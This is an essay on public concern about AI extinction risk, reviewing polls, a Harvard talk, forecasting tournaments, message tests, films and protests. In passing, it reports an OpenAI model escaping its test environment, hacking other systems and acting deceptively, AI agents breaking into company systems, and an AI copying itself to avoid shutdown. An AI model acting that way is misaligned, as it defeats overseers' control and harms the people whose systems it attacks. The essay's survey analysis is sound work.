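OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 is the most likely explanation for the early part of the rise. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, has hardly changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. At least 80% of the people in each of the Observatory's April 2023 surveys knew of ChatGPT, and the Observatory thought that news coverage of it might explain why unprompted awareness rose from 7% to 12%. This judgement is more believable because a campaign group has no obvious motive to credit a product launch.

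Even then, campaigning and product news overlapped. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems appeared in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 and a few weeks before the Observatory's second survey. Journalists reported the letter as part of the story about the new models, so researchers can't use surveys taken before and after that spring to separate the effect of campaigning from the effect of product news.

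Pew's results have been flat since 2023, which suggests that growing negativity about AI in general doesn't explain the later growth in unprompted awareness. Something seems to have led people to link AI to extinction in particular. For 2026, Barten guesses that people noticed how fast AI was improving and heard a lot about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, in what he calls the "rogue AI summer". The survey didn't ask people where they had got the idea.

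The most dramatic news came after his survey. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered the story, according to SmarterArticles. Polls soon followed. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) came out later that month, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found similar concern in Britain.

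It is harder to say how much of this concern was new. Almost a year earlier, the Yahoo News survey had found that a majority expected AI to destroy humanity. Views of AI were also becoming more negative before September. In July, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten adults believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. The September warnings may have made people more afraid of extinction without changing what they thought of AI in general.

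Campaign events are unlikely to have caused much of the national rise. Ten percentage points of the adult population of the United States is about 26 million people. To reach them through talks for 300 people, organisers would need almost 90,000 talks, even if every talk made all its listeners newly able to name AI as a risk. News coverage can reach far more people. Suppose that the Observatory's experiments are correct, that an article or video changes 40% of people's answers, and that half of those changes last. Half of all adults would then need to read or watch one such item to produce a rise of ten points, and television and social media can reach that many people.

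Marches can still raise awareness through news coverage, but the same bulletin may report a new model, a lawsuit and a resignation, which could raise it too. Campaign groups also tend to hold more events, and attract more volunteers and reporters, when AI is already in the news, so awareness and campaigning would rise together even if the campaigns had no effect. Any organisation active since December 2025 could truthfully say that awareness had risen by ten points in that time, even if its own work had reached nobody.

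Holding the campaign's events in a randomly chosen half of a group of towns could isolate the campaign's effect, because national news would reach both halves. But surveys that asked the Observatory's open question in those towns would need many more respondents than the Observatory's own surveys. With 300 respondents in each half and about 34% already naming AI, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the campaign's effect only if the campaign had raised awareness by about 11 points, more than the whole national rise since December 2025. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 9,000 respondents in each half, and somewhat more in practice because people in the same town tend to resemble one another.

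## Belief change at talks, debates and workshops

Organisers might expect a talk to change more minds than an article or video, because it lasts an hour or more rather than a few minutes and lets people object. About 180 people came to hear Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and many of them recorded their views before and after the talk.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether large language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may better understand what people want. The audience asked questions for about the last 13 minutes.

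### The figures from Harvard

Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their main question was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." Attendees had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 70% and still think that extinction is unlikely.

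Attendees answered anonymously, choosing one of seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most stayed in the same range (54 people), while 29 went up and 6 went down. For the mean to rise by 6.4 points, those 29 must have gone up by roughly 20 points or more on average, which is one step in the middle of the scale.

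The paper's abstract emphasizes the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the answers were grouped into ranges and the median could only jump from the midpoint of one range to that of another. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%.

People who had heard less about the subject beforehand moved further:

| Exposure to the arguments before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
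|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing, also raised their estimate. In total, 60% of the near-newcomers raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. If the experts had been as likely to go up as everybody else, there would have been only about a 1% chance that none of them would. This is fairly good evidence that they were harder to persuade. The evidence that the evening made experts less worried is much weaker, because only two of them lowered their estimates, and if each had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down a quarter of the time.

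Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard most of Soares's case and taken it into account. The order of the questions could also explain part of the pattern. Attendees rated their earlier exposure only after the event, when anyone Soares had just surprised might well decide they had known little beforehand.

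### What else could explain the shift

Kestin and Soares conclude that a single public event can shift people's views of the risk, particularly those of newcomers. They support this with a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the split they observed (29 answers rose and 6 fell) with an even chance of moving in either direction. Luck is a very poor explanation for that split, but the ratio would be the same if the audience had raised its answers to please the speaker.

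A demand effect of this kind is a real possibility. Anonymity helps, but the attendees had just spent an hour with Soares and knew which answer he hoped for. If ten of the 29 had moved up one middle range out of politeness, that alone would account for more than two of the 6.4 points. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure, but they see the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their minds. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. That is some evidence, because someone who was only being polite would have no obvious reason to claim more confidence. But people who have enjoyed a talk may give higher answers to everything, and a good speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

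The survey also had no control group and no later follow-up, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

The audience had also chosen to come. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the mean answer was 16.2% and the median 5%. The Harvard audience started at 50.5%, although the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies probably accounts for some of the gap. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

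This could bias the result in either direction. Nearly half of the matched attendees had heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts, and their views hardly changed, so a randomly drawn audience might change its views more. But newcomers who choose to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than newcomers who don't.

Half of the room is missing from the main result. Forty people answered only the survey before the event, 24 answered only the one after it, and the rest answered neither. Some may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of the 91 unmatched attendees moved, the average shift across the room was

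6.4 × 89 / 180 ≈ 3.2

or about three percentage points. The true figure could be lower still if some of them became less worried, or close to six if they reacted like everybody else.

Both authors were on stage, and one of them had written the book. They are open about this, and anybody can watch the recording to judge how two-sided the conversation was. But people with a stake in the result chose the question, the format and the analysis. An outsider's survey of the same audience a month later would add more than another significance test.

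### Months of argument between opponents

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, have organised two far more demanding exercises. One, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

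According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers of a forecasting tournament hoped that AI specialists and superforecasters would converge, but they didn't. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier to do when the answer won't be known for decades.

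Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous members. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions.

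The institute designed its next project to meet these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read texts arguing for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

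| Group | Median or typical time | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience (89) | about 1 hour | mean | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Sceptics (11) | 80 hours | median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants (11) | 31 hours | median | 25% | 20% |

The questions differed. The Harvard question had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction or a near-total and permanent collapse by 2100, and didn't tell people to assume that companies would be unrestrained.

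Comparing percentage points also exaggerates the contrast, because doubling an estimate of 0.10% adds only 0.10 percentage points. In terms of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), the Harvard mean rose by a factor of about 1.3 and the sceptics' median by a factor of 1.2. But the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, and almost as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them, so the results don't show a gradual shift towards concern among them. At the end, the median concerned participant's estimate was still more than 150 times as high as the median sceptic's.

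Six of the 11 people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, largely for reasons outside the discussion, and none raised them. Three of the six said that after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public were responding to the danger better than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a change in public consciousness that had just led to a statement by leading figures in AI.

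If campaigners persuade governments to act, well-informed people should conclude that the danger has fallen, and the campaign will look like a failure in a survey of their risk estimates. The Harvard question avoids this problem by including the condition that nobody restrains the companies. Most polls don't include such a condition.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. After the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

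The two groups disagreed about what such AI would do and how quickly. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. They distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The concerned participants reasoned from what has happened to other large animals since humans arrived on most continents. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, population collapse or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. These estimates are close, and much of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen this century.

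The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would catch an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

These results are consistent with the ones from Harvard. Rosenberg and colleagues picked people because they disagreed strongly and had already thought about the question. Their nearest equivalents at Harvard were the self-described experts, eight of whom didn't change their answers. The Harvard scale would also have hidden any change among Rosenberg's 11 sceptics, who all started and finished below 5% and would have ticked the lowest box both times. A short talk seems able to change the views of people hearing the argument for the first time, while much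 longer discussion seems to have little effect on those who have already rejected it.

### Which arguments reach AI researchers

AI researchers are an important audience for these events, and many haven't heard the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and about one in ten was a safety researcher. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

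Field found that researchers tend to hold one of two sets of beliefs. Some see AI as a controllable tool, think the catastrophic risks are overstated and expect to be able to turn off a system that misbehaves. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Those who knew the safety literature were more likely to be in the worried group. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

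There are reasons to doubt Field's inference that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the same AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. In the forecasting project, sceptics who spent weeks learning the arguments and could repeat them accurately remained sceptics. However, most of them weren't AI researchers, who might respond differently to the same material.

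The survey's reading experiment was a more direct test. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. Computer scientist Stuart Russell's text was about AI pursuing the wrong goals, Bill Joy's was an older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's was a vivid account of very rapid AI progress. The control was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, and some complained about texts that extrapolated naively from a graph. But the texts made little difference to beliefs, and even Aschenbrenner's text and the WIRED article drew similar responses.

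If people give much the same answers after reading an article that never mentions extinction as they do after reading a warning about it, some of the small change may come from answering the questions twice. The same could be true at Harvard. But Field's experiment was too small to settle this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so it could detect only a large difference. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

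Conversation may suit researchers better than reading. Vael Gates, whose interviews Field used to draw up the survey's list of objections, put the standard arguments to around 100 AI researchers in 2022 and asked for their reactions. Gates concluded that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. This is useful for choosing a speaker, though the reading people prefer won't necessarily change their minds.

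### What should count as success

A talk can increase agreement with the speaker even when the speaker is wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that the talk succeeded, although a campaigner who is confident about the danger may see it that way. Suppose Harvard had invited an equally skilled sceptic the following week, and the audience's average estimate had gone back down by six points. Both speakers could have published a statistically significant result, even though the average estimate would have ended where it began.

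A better aim would be more accurate estimates, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. So far, accuracy on nearer events doesn't show whose estimates to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But across all 38 questions, the participants who predicted best were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others. We therefore can't tell whether a rise from 50.5% to 56.9% makes estimates more accurate.

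These estimates may be too unreliable to support strong conclusions. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The format probably affects specialists less, but many people in a general audience have presumably never estimated the probability of extinction before.

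*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes replacing the single probability with two figures. If a die has a star on one side, and three other sides may or may not have one, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. The lower figure is what the evidence supports, and the higher one is what it doesn't rule out. A newcomer who left the Harvard talk thinking "I can't rule this out any more" and one who left thinking "this will probably happen" learned different things, but both might have ticked the same box. Asking for both figures would separate them, and would also show whether a talk had narrowed people's uncertainty or only made them feel surer. At Harvard, confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little before, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, which is a large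 rise after an hour on a question that specialists disagree about so widely.

Understanding is easier to check than accuracy. An organiser could ask people before and after a talk to write down the best argument on each side, then have graders from both camps mark the answers without knowing which were written before the talk. Kestin's counterarguments would have given a Harvard audience arguments to write down for both sides. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts disagreements over AI risk into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Another test could be to ask attendees which of these divides them from somebody on the other side, which they should be able to say if they understood the debate.

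By this standard, the eight weeks of argument did well even though the two sides barely changed their views. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he wanted to make the beliefs behind policy debates explicit, because people rarely state the estimate they start from. Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to judge them similarly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of these scholars reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned under what conditions each side's theory held.

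A treaty may not require persuading people to raise their estimates of the risk, though campaigners may object that understanding both sides doesn't produce one either. Some of the sceptics in the forecasting project thought that even a 1% risk was high, and one argued that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Similarly, 77% of Field's researchers said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

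## From concern to political action

Most people who tell pollsters that AI could end humanity take no political action over it, partly because other issues matter more to them. Campaigners try to make AI a higher priority for the public because they expect political action to follow.

### Worried, but more worried about other things

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Gallup instead asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that in each monthly poll from May to September 2026, no more than 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers and technology. Far more people named the government or inflation. Gallup dates the latest of these polls to 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned, so it can't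 show whether the warnings that followed raised the share. Gallup also has no separate category for AI, and it may have counted fears of losing a job to AI under unemployment.

Voters had similar priorities before the midterm elections in November. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reports that economic issues were by far the most common answer when voters could name one issue for their local congressional candidates to talk about. Five days before the vote, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

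Quinnipiac's and Gallup's results are compatible. Someone whose worry about AI is seven out of ten and whose worry about rent is eight will tell Quinnipiac they are concerned about AI and will answer "inflation" to Gallup. Rent is also a more immediate problem, and tenants know which politicians promise to address it.

People may also fail to see their worry as political. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Others felt that technological change simply happens to them. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public sees AI less as a problem of its own than as one of many things making life more pressured and less stable. If so, campaigners may get further by showing how AI relates to a problem people already rank highly than by trying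 to make AI itself a higher priority.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters care strongly about an issue, officials and organised interests largely decide it, and that in the United States the technology companies have the stronger lobby. A legislator who ignores a worry shared by 73% of voters loses little if almost none of them base their vote on it.

### Why warnings of extinction might not mobilise people

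Trippenbach and colleagues blame three habits of mind for the lack of a mass movement. The habits play different roles in their argument, and some are better supported than others.

The first is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and we defend ourselves by clinging to our existing worldview and playing down or rejecting the message. If so, people would notice a slogan as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and then dismiss it. However, Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments, found no effect, which weakens the case for the theory.

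The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years, but a person who expects the gain from the first seven months to repeat will predict less than a tenfold rise. Even highly educated people who know about the bias make this mistake. A scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore feels unrealistic, and readers dismiss it. This could explain why people see no urgency, but not why they would ignore somebody who told them that the danger was already here.

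The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better and engage with it more when they can relate it to themselves. For example, parents can imagine losing a child, even though nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they are inferring this from research on other subjects, and that no experiment has shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI. Their own results also fit the third premise much better than the first. The cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, came up repeatedly in their focus groups. Messages about children did well in the test described below, although these stories are about death. Unlike extinction, they describe something a parent can picture.

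Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is relative to others, to track searches for three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, but stayed very low overall. The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply with news of individual deaths, most of all with the news of Raine's death in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until that month and then rose too.

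This is suggestive, especially the last part, which links a particular harm to interest in regulation. But a death that leads to a lawsuit gets a different kind of news coverage from a one-sentence statement, so the graphs may partly compare amounts of coverage. Worried people may also search for the name of a book or a scientist rather than "AI extinction". The paper acknowledges that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

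### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to test which themes would move people to act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

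This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Asking people to choose among messages has advantages over asking them to rate each one, because many people give everything a high rating. The test was also large enough for its purpose. The 1,063 respondents made nearly 16,000 pairs of choices, and each message appeared about 3,500 times.

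Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it was lowest across all demographics.

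Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance out around zero and only show how the messages compare with each other. Jobs could have ranked first even if none of the 18 messages had moved anyone, and one theme would have ranked last even if all of them had led every respondent to a petition. The test didn't include a group that saw no message, so it can't show whether the messages made people more willing to act.

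Respondents also didn't have to act. They only said which message would be more likely to move them to, and people don't always do what they say they will, as a petition experiment discussed later under polarisation found. The focus groups give a particular reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action. People who think that keeping a job is their own responsibility may find a message about jobs compelling but respond by retraining, for example by taking a course in accounting software.

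Averages are also a poor guide to who will join a movement. Suppose one message brings 3% of its audience to a march and repels the other 97%, while another mildly pleases everybody and brings nobody. The second would score higher on average, even though only the first brought people to the march. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this point when they say that people already active on AI safety are unusual in being able to act on reminders of death, but they take this as a reason not to spread the extinction message more widely. It could equally be a reason to look for more such people, if there are enough of them.

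Each theme's score is based on only three sentences. One unpopular sentence, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, lowered the mental health average considerably. Without it, that theme scored about zero. Better-written sentences about extinction might have scored higher, though theme generally mattered more than style, and the result held across most groups.

The data were also collected before September 2026, when news of AI systems hacking companies and warnings from inside Anthropic reached a wide public. In October 2025, most respondents would have thought of such risks as speculation.

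Organisers could settle much of this with a different experiment. They could show each person one message or none, picked at random, then offer a real petition and count the signatures. If 2% signed without a message and 3% with one, they would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing messages about jobs, children and extinction with no message would take four groups, or about 15,000 people. That is a lot for an academic survey, but an established campaign group could run the test on its own mailing list, though it would learn only about people who had already signed up.

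### The case for naming extinction anyway

Soares doesn't dispute that people prefer hearing about jobs, but he objects to speakers who believe one thing and say another. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he proposes that speakers ask themselves whether they have "communicated the real core of the situation" as they see it. He thinks softened messages are useless at best, because they draw attention away from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because a listener can sense that something "smells fishy".

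The statement "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" passes Soares's test if the speaker believes it. People fail the test if they think superintelligence is the pressing danger but talk only about terrorists making bioweapons. They also fail if they think the danger is substantial but say it would be worth attention even if the chance were tiny. A reader had warned that people hear appeals to small chances of enormous disasters so often that they have learned to ignore them. Soares agreed that such appeals do damage, and saw them as another result of speakers not saying what they think.

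Another reader thought that speaking as if the danger were obvious could backfire, because listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and they lose an easy opening to say why they disagree. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious, and that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. The two positions are close in practice, since both would have a speaker state the concern plainly and leave room for listeners to respond.

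It is less clear what would count as success. After J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that ends badly, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI was getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought the answer showed that Vance was set on a race, while Soares thought it showed that he had begun to think about the right problem. Since the answer can support both readings, it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

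The plain-speaking camp got better evidence in September 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a report in a London local newspaper. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that "suddenly the message clicks" and credited Coxon's public statement that AI researchers seriously believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

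The tens of thousands of sign-ups are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people can't engage with extinction, but the message could still have put off nearly everyone else. The news in those weeks also included AI agents that had broken into companies' systems. People may have joined because of the warning, because of the hacking, or because the hacking made the warning believable.

### Starting with present harms and ending with extinction

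Focus groups held that summer are relevant to the last possibility. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played scripts about AI risk to conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so that researchers could see which passages worked. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round in late July and a second in August.

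In the first round, the script tried to make catastrophe plausible by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

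The narrative that worked with all four groups starts with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then tells the story of the escaped model, moves on to future dangers, including AI threatening humans on its own, and ends with specific regulations. Engagious therefore agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues about where to begin, but unlike them, it found a way to include extinction-scale danger in the message. This worked because a real incident made the danger concrete, much as Hiroshima had done for nuclear war.

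The evidence is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, and it doesn't name a client. Between rounds, it added the incident to the script, openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary also doesn't describe a group that heard about extinction before jobs, so the results can't show that the order matters. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that an actual incident persuades conservatives better than a chief executive's warning, and treat the rest as a useful starting point.

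Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but accepted particular measures. Some conservative men feared that regulation would bind America but not China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. If these reactions are typical, people don't have to believe that extinction is likely before they approve of the measures a campaign wants, but the campaign still has to make them care enough to tell a legislator.

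### What two films achieved

Campaigners on nuclear war and climate change faced the same problem with dangers that were also large and hard to picture. *The Day After* (1983), a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, drew about 100 million viewers on its first night. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) showed Al Gore lecturing on global warming. Trippenbach and colleagues list both among the films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. Researchers who measured the films' effects found smaller and shorter-lived changes than that description suggests.

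*Before and After The Day After* (Adams et al., 1986) compared telephone surveys from just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, and found hardly any change in public opinion on nuclear issues. One explanation is that most viewers already feared nuclear war. The film may have had more effect through Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed, since Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and a new Soviet leader had come to power in between. But a survey of the public would have missed any influence the film had on policy through him.

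Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people who watched *An Inconvenient Truth* knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions. Their willingness didn't necessarily turn into action. The audience at a talk on AI risk might well behave the same way, which is a reason to distrust any survey that measures what people intend to do but not what they later do.

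*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) tested whether *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere to make up for one's own. To avoid selection bias, Jacobsen compared postcode areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearby areas rose by 50% relative to the others. The two sets of areas had followed similar patterns at other times, which makes the film a likely cause.

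Jacobsen found little evidence that people who had bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later. Few households bought offsets at all, so a 50% rise was a small number of people. Still, the film measurably changed behaviour by warning about a danger that most viewers had not experienced. It helped that concerned viewers could buy an offset with a credit card the same evening. Joining a campaign is harder, and there is no equivalent purchase for AI risk, so organisers who want action after a talk may need to have the petition or letter ready before people go home.

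### Marches and meetings with legislators

Protests over AI in London have grown since 2023, when two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office, according to Foot. The march past AI companies' offices on 28 February 2026 was much larger, though estimates of its size differ. PauseAI put it at more than 300 people, while Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, describes marching with thousands. PauseAI's figure is more believable because organisers seldom undercount their own events.

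In mid-September, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the danger, campaigners protested outside Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) presented the protest as a response to the warning from Anthropic. PauseAI returned in November, marching from the BBC to Downing Street. Anadolu Ajansı, an established news agency, reported "hundreds" of marchers and described placards that read, in translation, "The stupidest way to die" and "It's still not too late to regulate". Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000 and says PauseAI called it the group's largest rally so far, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from, so "hundreds" is the safer description.

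Hundreds of people also joined the March Against the Machines on 5 December, as both Mills and Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) report. Socialist Worker is a partisan paper that supports such protests, but its reporter spoke to marchers. A group of 35 had come by coach from north Devon, where a company plans a huge data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought. The sign-up form from Pull The Plug, which organised the march, listed climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, but none for AI safety. At least one placard, "Stop AI before it stops us", seemed to refer to existential risk.

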